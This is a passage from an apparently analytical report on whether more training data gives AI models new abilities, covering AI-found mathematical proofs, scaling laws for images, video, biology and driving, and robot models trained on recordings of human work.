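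Alpöge contributed ideas as well as the question. By his own account, he had planned to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a comparable setting for the real problem. Claude then outpaced him and supplied many of the steps that he found most surprising. In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) writes that Alpöge has been exceptionally good at getting new theorems out of AI. Persiflage guesses that both his skill and his access to better models and more computing power played a part, but leaves open how much each contributed.

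An earlier attempt involved less expert planning. Anthropic reports that an employee asked a research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a related result. The hypothesis concerns points called zeros, and mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of them lie where the hypothesis predicts. Claude raised this minimum to 67.2%, drawing on decades of earlier research.

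All these solutions were new in that they went beyond the training data, but they are much weaker evidence about what more practice adds. Anthropic describes its 3-SAT system only as an internal research model, and OpenAI has not named the model it used for the Hirsch result. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much pretraining, reinforcement learning and long searches by the finished model each contributed. To find out, a developer would have to give the same open problems to versions of one model that differed only in how much they had practised.

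### Known methods and new ideas

A solution can be new even if it uses only known methods. Anthropic's 3-SAT paper cites 92 earlier works, on subjects as far apart as the complexity of tensor networks and the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. This suggests that the algorithm, or at least its explanation, combines work from distant fields, although a reference list doesn't show how a model found its idea. Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs. Experts could therefore quickly understand the central idea, although none of them had found it in 27 years.

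The proof of the Riemann hypothesis can be traced more clearly to earlier work, an argument by Stepanov that settles a similar problem about functions instead of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument uses the number of times a function vanishes at a point, which mathematicians study by differentiating the function. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so Claude proposed using a long chain of theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain has about √X links, so a sum up to a million needs about a thousand. Stepanov's strategy and theta lifts were already known, but using such a chain to replace repeated vanishing was new. The simplified setting also supplied new ideas from Fourier analysis.

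This is a much harder kind of recombination than *Skill-Mix* tests, because nobody told the model which tools to combine. Most human mathematics also builds on existing tools, so recombining them can still count as a new ability. It's too early to say how much of the proof is new. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page explanation for human readers, but it reduces the central inequality to 13 statements that it does not prove outright, so readers still need the Lean code for a complete proof. Human experts have got further with an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

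Fortnow thinks that P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, will need fundamentally different ideas. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he argues that a proof that the answer is no would have to rule out every possible efficient algorithm, and that nobody has a good approach. He says that setting language models to work on the problem is like getting many cavemen to cooperate on reaching the moon. A reader replied that people could once have said the same about the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, because a proof had to rule out every possible arrangement. Mathematicians eventually proved it with techniques that did not exist when Kepler proposed it.

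The reply shows that new techniques can solve a problem that seemed hopeless, but not that AI will invent them. Still, Fortnow has underestimated AI before, which is a reason to be cautious about his forecasts. In 2022, he described a system that could fill in and verify the details of his proofs as a distant dream. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years. He no longer predicts what AI will prove next, except that he still doesn't expect it to settle P versus NP on its own.

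## Images, video, biology and driving: does ability follow the falling error?

Loss also falls smoothly with scale for photographs, video, protein sequences and traffic records, but ability improves much less consistently. Some video models have learned to do tasks that nobody trained them for, while some models of proteins and cells have grown larger without getting better at the tasks biologists need them for.

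### One design on many kinds of data

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained transformers on photographs, video clips, mathematics problems and pairs of images and captions. They changed little from one kind of data to the next except settings such as the network's width and depth. The models predicted one token at a time, as language models do. In a photograph, for example, a token was the red, green or blue value of one pixel. The loss on every kind of data followed a power law plus a floor.

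The table gives the exponents for model size, because the researchers varied the amount of data in only a few cases. The figure for text comes from earlier language models.

| Kind of data | Exponent | Reducible loss left with a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.07 | 85% |
| Photographs, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.24 | 58% |
| Photographs, 16 × 16 pixels | 0.22 | 60% |
| Photographs, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.13 | 74% |
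| Video | 0.24 | 58% |
| Mathematics problems harder than those in training | 0.16 | 69% |

The researchers could not estimate a floor for text, so the first row covers the whole loss and is not strictly comparable with the others. The three rows for photographs use the same hundred million pictures, shrunk to different sizes. The exponent therefore depends on the amount of detail in the data as well as on their content.

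Models with a billion parameters predicted photographs of 8 × 8 pixels almost perfectly, but images that small are blurs, so this brought little useful ability. Henighan and colleagues also took models trained on 32 × 32 photographs and trained them further to name the object in each one. Beyond about 10 million parameters, larger models were barely better at predicting pixels but kept getting better at naming objects. Much of what people would call a picture's content apparently affects only the last small part of the loss.

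With captioned images, the largest models gained about as much information about a caption from its picture as two or three words contain.

The mathematics problems came from a program that can set their difficulty. The models were trained on levels 3 to 10 and tested on levels 1 to 19. Larger models did better above level 10, but models of different sizes did about equally well at every level if they had the same training loss. Size therefore helped with unfamiliar problems only by lowering the loss on familiar ones. Ability beyond the training data did improve as the loss fell, but Henighan and colleagues expected some errors above level 10 even from a model with zero training loss.

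### Why the exponents differ

A theory that Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed in 2020 relates the exponent to the number of independent ways in which examples vary. Call this number d. Halving the distance between points on a line takes twice as many points. In a square it takes four times as many, and in a cube eight times. With D examples, the typical gap between neighbours is therefore proportional to D^(−1/d). A network that fills the gaps with straight pieces makes errors proportional to the square of the gap, and the loss grows with the square of the error, so

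reducible loss ∝ D^(−4/d)

If examples vary in 10 ways, the exponent is 0.4, and ten times the data leaves 40% of the reducible loss. If they vary in 40 ways, the exponent is 0.1 and 79% is left. This would explain why sharper photographs have smaller exponents, since more pixels can vary in more ways. The data exponent of 0.37 that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for text would mean that text varies in about 11 ways. But nobody can directly count the ways text varies, and the quantization model explains the same exponents by how quickly useful patterns become rarer.

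Repeated examples also flatten the curve. Suppose loss falls with an exponent of 0.3 when every example is different, but collecting ten times as many examples only doubles the number of different ones. The exponent for total examples is then only 0.09, so ten times the data leaves 81% of the reducible loss, rather than the 50% it would leave without repetition.

Noise mostly raises the lowest loss a model can reach. If noise accounts for 95% of the loss, a model that learns half of what can be learned lowers its total loss by only 2.5%. Noise this heavy makes progress hard to see and the underlying pattern hard to learn.

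None of this determines which abilities a model gains. For example, video had one of the larger exponents in the table, but we can't infer from that what a video model can do.

### Video models and tasks nobody trained them for

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Google's video generator Veo could do other visual tasks when given only an image and a written instruction. In the maze task, the instruction was to slide a red circle along the white path to a green one. Given ten attempts, Veo 3 found a legal route through 78% of mazes on a 5 × 5 grid, compared with 14% for its predecessor Veo 2, which was about half a year older. When asked to line up all the animals in a picture, Veo 2 produced the right number about as often as chance, while Veo 3 did so in up to 93% of cases within ten attempts.

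Veo 3 could also colour in separate objects, and its average overlap with the correct outlines was 0.74, where 1 is perfect. Specialised programs still did better at this and at finding edges.

These abilities are new in that the older version mostly lacked them, but they may not go beyond the training data, because web video could well include solved mazes. The comparison also can't separate the effect of data from other changes between versions. A language model rewrites the instructions before Veo receives them, which probably explains how Veo solved Sudokus. But Wiedemer and colleagues found that a language model alone could not reliably solve the mazes from a picture. They also found that on a task of completing symmetrical patterns, the best and worst prompts differed by 40 percentage points for familiar shapes and 64 for random ones, so one failed prompt is weak evidence that a model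 lacks an ability.

A year later, Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *Video models are in-context learners*, reported that two newer generators, Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5, could learn from examples in the input, as GPT-3 had done with text. One of their tests was a rule for changing colours that they had made up:

r′ = 255 − b, g′ = g, b′ = (r + 128) mod 256

Here r, g and b are the old red, green and blue values of a pixel. When Omni received this rule in words, it did no better than leaving the picture unchanged. One worked example reduced its error in 31 of the 32 input arrangements tested. Using four examples instead of one reduced it further in 28 of them. Because the rule was new, memorization is unlikely to explain the improvement.

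Examples also helped both generators track people's joints and work out which way surfaces face. They helped less consistently with reasoning tasks, where the generators sometimes mixed up the contents of several examples. Both generators still perform worse than specialised programs. Both can also take in text and images as well as video, and Hochlehnert and colleagues leave open whether a model trained only on video would learn from examples.

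### Physics at familiar and unfamiliar speeds

If prediction forces understanding, a model should be able to learn physics by watching videos. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, set out the objection that a model that only watches cannot push a cup to see what happens, so it has to separate causes from coincidences without experiments.

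*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested the argument on videos from a simple physics simulator, in which balls rolled, collided or flew in an arc. Kang, Yue and colleagues trained models from scratch on between 30,000 and 3 million videos. They gave each model three frames, enough to work out the speed of every ball, and had it continue the video.

For a ball rolling steadily at a familiar speed, the error in speed fell from 0.022 for a small model with little data to 0.012 for a large model with the most data. The measuring program had an error of 0.010 even on correct videos, so the large model had almost no room to improve. When the ball's speed or size was outside the training range, the large model's error was 0.427. More data did not reliably reduce this kind of error. As the data grew a hundredfold, one model's error on unfamiliar cases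 fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358.

The mistakes suggest that the models were copying the nearest training example. One model, trained on fast balls moving in both directions, sometimes made a slow ball turn round. Another, trained only on red balls and blue squares, turned a blue ball into a square. This kind of mistake occurred in all 1,400 tests.

Results were much better for new combinations of objects. In a second simulator, each video showed four of eight types of object, such as jars, bars and balls, falling and hitting one another. The researchers kept 10 of the 70 possible combinations for testing, and people judged whether the generated videos broke the laws of physics.

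| Combinations in training | Training videos | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 600,000 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

The number of videos grew along with the number of combinations, so the table cannot fully separate the effect of volume from that of variety. But the first model already did well on the six combinations it was trained on, so it probably had enough videos but too few combinations, as people who stress variety would expect.

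Video models also did poorly in tests with real footage. Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 experiments, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, and had video models continue the recordings. A score of 100% meant a generated video matched the real one as well as a second take of the same experiment did. The best model in early 2025 scored 29.5%, and models that made more realistic videos did no better at physics.

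Some of the fault lay in the test. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) rewrote over a third of the prompts, some of which described events that did not happen, and removed irrelevant movement from the reference videos. These changes noticeably altered the ranking of six newer models, moving the original leader to third. Small differences between models on the first version therefore mean little.

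Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, avoided comparing videos with a recording. They asked for videos of two objects whose motions must be related. Two blocks of different mass on identical ramps should reach the bottom together, for instance, whatever the camera angle or playback speed. If a and b are two quantities that ought to be equal, such as the blocks' arrival times, the score is

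S = 1 − |a − b| / (|a| + |b|)

Arrival times of 1.0 and 1.2 seconds would score 0.91. None of the six generators averaged above 0.42 over eight kinds of motion, although all scored around 0.8 on a standard test of visual quality. The lowest scores are hard to interpret. Every generator scored below 0.08 on a test of which block slides further after a collision. Random distances would give the right order about half the time, so many of those videos probably never showed a usable collision.

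In tests by Thozhiyoor and colleagues, larger versions of two generators scored higher on physics on average, although the researchers conclude that making a network larger does not improve its physics. The average rose from 0.21 to 0.42 for Wan and from 0.15 to 0.20 for Cosmos, but the larger versions did worse on a few kinds of motion.

A model may also represent more physics than its videos show. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran video generators in reverse on real and simulated clips and recorded the networks' internal activity. A simple classifier could use this activity to identify whether a clip was physically possible, with about 81% accuracy for the best generator, compared with 50% for guessing. It could not do this from the compressed video that the network receives as input, so the network must have computed something related to physical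 plausibility. Recognizing whether a clip is possible is still far from calculating where a ball will land.

Different training can make video models better at unfamiliar motion. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) reports that a video model rewarded for motion that follows Newton's laws improved on drops higher, throws faster and ramps steeper than any in its training. But the researchers supplied the law through the reward, so the model did not have to discover it by watching.

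The narrow finding by Kang and colleagues has held up. Nobody has shown that more videos from the same range of speeds teach a model to handle speeds outside it, and Esmati and colleagues cite a second evaluation, from 2026, that supports the finding. The implications for generators trained on web video are less clear. Kang and colleagues' models had at most 456 million parameters and were trained on only a few kinds of event. Web video covers a vast range of speeds and objects, which leaves far fewer everyday situations outside it. *World Models* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether watching is enough or a model also has to act.

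### Proteins, genomes and cells

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, so a language model can learn from proteins by predicting missing letters. Lin, Akin and colleagues trained a series of these models, called ESM-2, with 8 million to 15 billion parameters (*Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic-level protein structure with a language model*, 2023). As loss fell, the models' internal activity contained more information about how each chain folds in space, although they were pretrained only on sequences. This is one of the best cases outside text of a new ability arising from one kind of data. It makes sense because evolution keeps the sequences that fold properly, and parts of a chain that touch tend to change together.

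Another ability, predicting whether a mutation will damage a protein, stopped improving as models grew. Biologists can estimate the damage from how much less probability a model assigns to the mutated sequence than to the original. On ProteinGym, a collection of over 200 sets of laboratory measurements, the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2 did best, and the versions with 3 and 15 billion parameters did slightly worse. One likely reason is that the probability of a sequence also reflects which organisms biologists have chosen to study. A larger model learns this bias better, which lowers its loss without improving its predictions about mutations.

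Near-duplicates are another possible cause. Databases contain the same protein from many related species, often with only a few letters changed. *The Fickleness of Scaling Laws*, an essay by the investment firm Compound, reports that a widely used collection has under 70 million sequences left after merging those that are at least half alike. *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that training repeatedly on such a collection brought diminishing returns or overfitting. Adding more varied proteins, from DNA collected in places like soil and seawater, helped to avoid both. The learning method still worked in this case, but the original data lacked variety.

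Models of whole genomes have had clearer successes. Evo 2 (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2025) has up to 40 billion parameters and learned to predict the next letter of DNA from 9.3 trillion letters covering all branches of life. Without labelled examples, it could separate many harmful mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, from harmless ones. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) used Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made about 300 of these genomes in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. The genomes were new, and every gene had to work with the others. But the researchers had first trained the models further on related viruses and used a well-known virus as a template, so the models were recombining and varying a known design.

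For safety reasons, Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. Although the model trained on trillions of DNA letters from other organisms, it was about as good as chance at predicting the effects of mutations in proteins from human viruses.

Cell models have the weakest record. They learn from tables that show how active each gene is in each of millions of cells. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five large pretrained models and two other neural networks. In one test, the models had to predict what happens to a cell when researchers boost two genes at once. The rival method just added up the effects of boosting each gene separately:

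predicted change for A and B = change for A + change for B

None of the networks beat this rule, which assumes that neither gene changes the other's effect. Finding such interactions is a main reason for wanting a more complex model. For genes not altered in the training data, no network consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the same prediction for every gene.

Noisy measurement probably explains part of this. Measuring a cell's gene activity destroys the cell and catches only some of its molecules, and laboratories handle samples differently. According to Compound, over 90% of the entries in a table of these measurements are often zero. The scoring may also understate the networks' ability. Most genes hardly respond to any one change, so a prediction of little response scores well when averaged over thousands of genes.

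The type of measurement seems to matter as well. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that pretraining on ordinary cells helped their linear model little more than random numbers would, while data from other experiments that altered genes helped more. A million undisturbed cells may contain little information about how a cell responds to being disturbed. The objection that passive observation cannot reveal causes has better support here than in video.

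C2S-Scale, by Rizvi, Levine and colleagues (2025), is the main counterexample. It represents each cell as a list of gene names, ordered from most to least active, and trains language models of up to 27 billion parameters on over 50 million cells. The researchers used it to search more than 4,000 drugs for one that would make tumour cells more visible to the immune system only when a weak immune signal was already present. The search identified silmitasertib, which had not been reported to have this effect. In the laboratory, the drug had no effect alone, but together with a low dose of the signalling protein interferon it raised the relevant marker by about 50%. Google, which helped to build the model, reported that smaller versions could not detect such a conditional effect.

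An experiment confirmed this prediction in a type of cell that the model had not seen in training. But the result covers only one drug in cell cultures, and it doesn't show how often the model's other suggestions would fail. C2S-Scale also began as a language model trained on ordinary text, and its further training included biology papers, so its ability cannot be credited to cell measurements alone.

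### Driving

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published one of the largest scaling studies of driving, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025). Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues trained transformers on 500,000 hours of driving to predict how all the vehicles and people in a scene, including Waymo's own car, will move. Loss fell as a power law with computation. The best model size and the best amount of data also grew as powers of computation, and the exponent for model size was about 1.5 times the exponent for data. With ten times the computation, the best model is therefore roughly four times as large and uses roughly 2.5 times as much data.

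Predicting a recording is easier than driving. In a recording, each prediction starts from where the car really was, whatever the model predicted before. When the model drives, its earlier mistakes affect where the car is. If it makes ten decisions a second and one in a thousand is bad, it will make a bad one every 100 seconds on average, and each may put the car in a position that good drivers rarely get into. The training data contain few such positions, so it was not obvious that lower loss would mean better driving. The study's most useful result is that larger models also did better in simulations where the car's choices affected what happened next.

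That is good evidence, at least in simulation, that driving ability improves as loss falls. The models improved gradually at something they could already do, and the study does not report manoeuvres that only the largest could perform. The models are also given the positions of other road users, so the study does not test whether scale helps a car detect them.

A self-driving car's safety depends heavily on rare events, where averages are least informative. Something that happens once in 100,000 hours of driving would appear about five times in Waymo's dataset. If a model needed 1,000 examples to learn the right response, it would need 100 million hours of driving. It might need fewer examples if it could combine what it knows about fallen trees and oncoming lorries, for instance. A scaling curve for average loss would look much the same whether or not it could do this.

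### Missing content or missing volume

When an ability fails to appear, the data may lack something the ability requires, or there may be too little data. Flat performance across the models tested doesn't show which explanation is right, because the ability might appear in a model slightly larger than the largest one.

A better experiment would train one series of models on increasingly large samples of the same mixture, covering at least a thousandfold range. A second series would keep the total fixed but replace a small share of the examples with ones that contain the suspected missing content. If the ability stays absent in the first series and appears in the second, the original data had too little of that content. If it appears in the first series too, too little data was at least part of the problem.

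Kang and colleagues ran a small version of the second series. Every training set had 200,000 videos of rolling balls, but some sets included only very slow and very fast balls. In videos generated by models trained on those sets, medium-speed balls drifted towards very slow or very fast speeds. When the researchers put some of the medium speeds back, keeping the total at 200,000 videos, the models could handle most of the speeds that were still missing. With collisions, the models handled a gap surrounded by familiar speeds, but not speeds beyond the range of the training data.

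A third series should use the original data with a different training method. The internal activity of video generators suggests that a model may have the information it needs and fail to use it. If a new reward elicits the ability without new examples, neither the content nor the amount of data was the obstacle, although a reward that encodes the laws of motion also adds information.

Researchers can sometimes show that no amount of data would be enough, by finding two situations that look identical in the data but end differently. In some of the simulated videos, a ball was wider or narrower than a gap by less than a pixel. Without sharper video, the model could not have predicted which balls would get through, however many videos it was trained on.

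Cell models would be a good place to try the full experiment. Researchers could train on 100,000, a million, 10 million and 100 million undisturbed cells, then repeat the largest run with 1% of the cells replaced by cells with a gene switched off. They would test the models on genes that were never switched off in the training data. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' results suggest that the 1% would help more than going from 10 million to 100 million cells, but they compared existing models and datasets, which also differed in many other ways.

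## Robots: what more recordings of physical work have produced

Robots are the clearest new test of whether more data of one kind brings new abilities, because people have only recently begun to collect the data. Language models started with an internet full of text. Hoque, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *EgoDex* that no dataset of that size exists for skilled work with the hands. The web has many cooking videos, but they don't record each finger's position or the commands that would make a robot's arm repeat the movement. Several companies now pay people to record this kind of data, and train models on increasingly large collections of it. Most of these companies sell robots or robot software, so their technical reports deserve more trust than their launch videos.

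### How people record physical work

In remote control, an operator steers a robot's arms while a computer stores the camera images and every movement. The recordings match the robot exactly, but each hour of recording requires both a robot and an operator. According to *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a technical report from the electronics company Xiaomi, the recordings also tend to cover a narrow range of tasks and places. Generalist, a robotics start-up, says operators work slowly because they can't feel what the robot is touching and they see it with a delay.

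Hand-held grippers let people record physical work without a robot. A person does a job with mechanical pincers like those on a robot's arm, while cameras and sensors record how the pincers move. Xiaomi gathered more than 100,000 hours of recordings this way in homes, offices, factories and outdoor spaces.

People can also work with their bare hands while wearing a camera on their head, and software then has to work out from the video where their hands were. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, pays people to film their chores and collects the video through a phone app. In *Introducing Index*, Figure reports that the app receives 30 minutes of video every second, or about 43,000 hours a day before filtering. Figure discards footage that closely resembles what it already has. Every 1,000 hours in the collection, called Index, cover 373 tasks in 116 places.

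A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. In pretraining, it predicts the next few movements in a recording, and its loss is usually the average squared difference between the predicted movements and the real ones. People and robots have different bodies, so researchers describe each movement relative to where the hand began:

ΔW_t = W_0⁻¹ W_t

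W_0 is the wrist's position and orientation at the start, and W_t is its position and orientation a moment later. Measured relative to W_0, moving the hand 10 centimetres forward looks the same for a tall person, a short person and a robot arm.

Prediction error does not always show whether a robot can complete a task. A gripper that closes one centimetre short of a handle has made only a small error, but it misses the handle. If a robot picks up a mug from the left when the person in the recording reached from the right, the error is large even though the robot succeeded.

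### GEN-0 and GEN-1

In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* described models trained on 270,000 hours of recordings from homes, warehouses and workplaces. With further training, models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped getting better at predicting movements in a long task that Generalist had left out of the training data, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. Generalist calls this difference a "phase transition", but small speech and language models also stop benefiting from extra data, and three model sizes are too few to show whether the change is sudden.

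Generalist pretrained models on different amounts of data and then gave each the same further training on 16 sets of tasks. Prediction error followed a power law with no floor, which means the formula has error approaching zero as data grows. Actual error can't keep falling toward zero, because two people often do the same job in different ways and no model could predict which way comes next. The formula may still work well over the range Generalist measured.

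More pretraining also raised success rates on real robots, as judged by evaluators who did not know which model they were watching. Beyond pretraining, these models trained on only 5.6 hours of recordings of the tasks themselves. The highest success rates, up to 99%, required both the full pretraining data and more than 550 hours of task recordings.

Generalist concludes that the quality and diversity of data matter more than volume, but its published comparison only partly supports this. It compared eight pretraining datasets from different suppliers, some with recordings of specific tasks and others of whatever people felt like doing. A model pretrained on two types of recording from one supplier had a higher prediction error than models pretrained on either type alone, but it did better than both on a measure that accounts for the whole spread of a model's predictions. Generalist uses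 both measures to judge a model, so it's hard to say which dataset was best.

GEN-1 followed in April 2026. Generalist pretrained it on half a million hours of recordings from devices that people wear while working, and used no robot data at this stage. It then trained the model on about one hour of robot recordings for each task.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
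| Folding a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The step from 62% to 99% matters a lot to a factory, but it is weak evidence about the effect of more data, because Generalist also used more computation, changed the pretraining method, and added reinforcement learning and new techniques for running the finished model. GEN-1 also learned each of these tasks from recordings of that task, so the scores show how reliably it performs them but not whether it can do anything that nobody demonstrated.

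### Human video and hand-held grippers

Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, varied the amount of data more cleanly. They pretrained one model design on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of video from head-worn cameras. Each version then had the same further training on robot demonstrations of five delicate tasks, such as unscrewing a bottle cap and moving liquid with a syringe. There were 100 demonstrations for every task except rolling up a shirt, which had 20. The error in predicting people's movements in new videos fell in a straight line against the logarithm of the data:

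L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

The paper defines D as the number of hours, but the formula would then give a negative error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. D probably stands for thousands of hours. If so, the error fell from 0.024 to 0.015, each doubling of the data removed about 0.002, and the formula would reach zero error at roughly 3 million hours. Index receives that much raw video in ten weeks, so a company could soon find out where the error stops following the formula.

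The robot's average score on the five tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.71 and showed no sign of levelling off. The score includes partial credit. In a task where the robot moves fruit with tongs, for example, it earns 0.4 for picking up the tongs, even if it never touches the fruit. Still, the scores rose steadily as the prediction error fell, which is good evidence that the two are correlated when only the amount of data changes.

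The content of the recordings also mattered. When Zheng and colleagues pretrained a model on wrist movements without finger movements, it did poorly on all the tasks and often gripped tools too weakly. More hours of wrist movements would presumably not have taught it how to use its fingers.

Xiaomi ran a similar experiment with recordings from hand-held grippers, using about 20,000 of its 100,000 hours. It first varied the amount of data for a 5-billion-parameter model, then varied the model's size while using all 20,000 hours. Every model received the same further training, mostly on recordings from real robots. Xiaomi then tested the models on storing shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa, in rooms and with objects that were new to the robot.

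| Gripper recordings | Parameters | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 billion | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 5 billion | 53% |
| 10,000 hours | 5 billion | 69% |
| 20,000 hours | 5 billion | 75% |
| 20,000 hours | 2 billion | 61% |
| 20,000 hours | 10 billion | 79% |

Increasing the gripper recordings from 2,500 to 20,000 hours cut the failure rate from 47% to 25%. The largest improvement was in storing shoes, which the model without gripper recordings never did successfully and the model with 20,000 hours did 75% of the time. This fits the definition of an emergent ability, but all the models had practised storing shoes in their later training, so the extra recordings made that training effective rather than replacing it. The test was probably also small, since the three model sizes succeeded at storing shoes 58%, 75% and 92% of the time, which matches 7, 9 and 11 successes in 12 attempts.

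The finished model beat its rivals on four simulated benchmarks but still scored low on the harder ones. On RoboDojo, which tests abilities including precision, memory and completing long tasks, it succeeded in 13.9% of attempts overall and 3.6% of those with open-ended instructions. RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchens, is more informative about new skills because it includes combinations of steps missing from the training data. The model completed 80% of short tasks, 57% of longer tasks that were in its training data, and 32% of longer tasks that were not. The next best system completed 15% of that last group.

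Unreliable steps could explain many of these failures. A five-step task succeeds only 33% of the time if each step works 80% of the time. The drop from 57% to 32% suggests that unfamiliar combinations also cause some failures, unless those tasks were harder for other reasons. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* measured the effect of more recordings on the four household tasks but not on these combinations, though the combinations would have been a better test of whether scale brings new skills.

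### Thirty unfamiliar homes

On 17 September 2026, Figure announced Helix 2.5, a model that controls the whole body of a humanoid robot. Figure had rented 30 homes around San Francisco Bay and sent robots into them to fold towels, pick up toys and make beds. It had collected no data in these homes, and the particular towels, toys and bedding did not appear in the recordings it used to teach the three tasks.

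The experiment compared two sets of models that differed only in pretraining. Both started from random weights, but one learned the tasks directly and the other learned from Index first. Because neither set built on a model trained on text, the experiment is an unusually pure test of one kind of data. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a detailed summary on a Korean developers' forum, gives the counts from Figure's chart. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole job without a person stepping in.

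| Task | Without Index | With Index | What one attempt involved | Estimated success per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) | 4 towels | 54%, rising to 89% |
| Picking up toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) | 13 to 15 toys | 81%, rising to 94% |
| Making a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) | 2 pillows and 2 duvet corners | 58%, rising to 91% |
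| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) | | |

The last column assumes that a robot's successes on different items are independent, which is only roughly true, since a cramped bedroom makes every part of the job harder. Even so, it shows how much the choice of score matters. Picking up 14 toys in a row, like getting every token right in a long answer, requires every step to succeed, so a rise from 81% to 94% on each toy can appear as an eightfold gain. Without Index, the robot could probably already pick up most toys. Pretraining made it much more reliable, which is valuable, but may not have given it a new skill.

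Figure also reported a scaling law. It pretrained models on four nested portions of Index, the largest eight times the size of the smallest, and kept the model's size and later training fixed. Using the three smaller runs, it predicted the error of the largest to within 0.54% of the whole range. This law is about predicting the robot's next movement, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a report by Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技. The 56% success rate comes from comparing pretraining on Index with no pretraining. Neither result shows how many more beds a robot would make if the data doubled again.

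### What the critics object to

Adcock (2026), Figure's founder, called generalising, or "doing work in unseen places", the holy grail of robotics. Two people in the industry quickly disputed that Helix 2.5 had come close to it, according to *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园).

Tony Zhao, who runs the rival home-robot company Sunday Robotics, replied that useful work takes both generalisation and reliability, and Helix failed 183 times. His own company had reported 778 successes in 785 attempts at folding laundry. But each of those attempts involved one garment, whereas Figure's robot had to fold four towels and put them all in a basket. The estimate of 89% per towel is a fairer comparison with Sunday's 99%, but it still puts Helix well behind, and a robot that fails with one towel in nine is too unreliable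 to handle glasses.

Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded the motion-control company Synapticon, thinks the results prove that robots trained by imitation cannot generalise at all. By generalising, he means working in a new place every time. A robot that fails 44% of the time does not meet that standard, but neither does a robot that drops towels in its own laboratory. To show that unfamiliar homes caused the failures, one would need the success rate in familiar homes, and Figure has something close to this. According to 腾讯科技, Helix 2.5 did about as well in the 30 new homes as the previous model, Helix 02, did on the same job in the place where Figure had recorded its training data, and it needed half as much task data. The two models differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that many of the failures come from the difficulty of the work itself.

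Ensslen worries more that a robot trained to copy movements will repeat them without understanding why they failed. 极客公园 links this impatience to GPT-6, which has raised some engineers' expectations by trying an action, watching the result and correcting itself. Helix does correct some mistakes, for instance by stepping back to get a better angle or walking round the bed to pull the other corner. People do the same when they make a bed, so Helix could have learned this from Index.

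The most important limit, which Figure itself states, is that Helix was trained separately for each of its three tasks, with recordings from other places, resulting in three specialised models. Only the homes and the objects were new to them. None of the three tasks made up more than 1.9% of Index, but 1.9% of 100,000 hours would be 1,900 hours of people making beds.

### When robots can learn from watching people

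The best evidence that more robot data can produce a new ability comes from an experiment on learning from human video. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, on four tasks that the robot recordings covered only in part. For each task, people wearing cameras spent three to five hours recording the missing part. The researchers then trained the model on an equal mixture of this video and the most similar robot recordings, and compared it with a model trained on the robot recordings alone.

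| Job | Shown only in the human video | Robot recordings only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The test kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The test bedroom | 25% | 50% |
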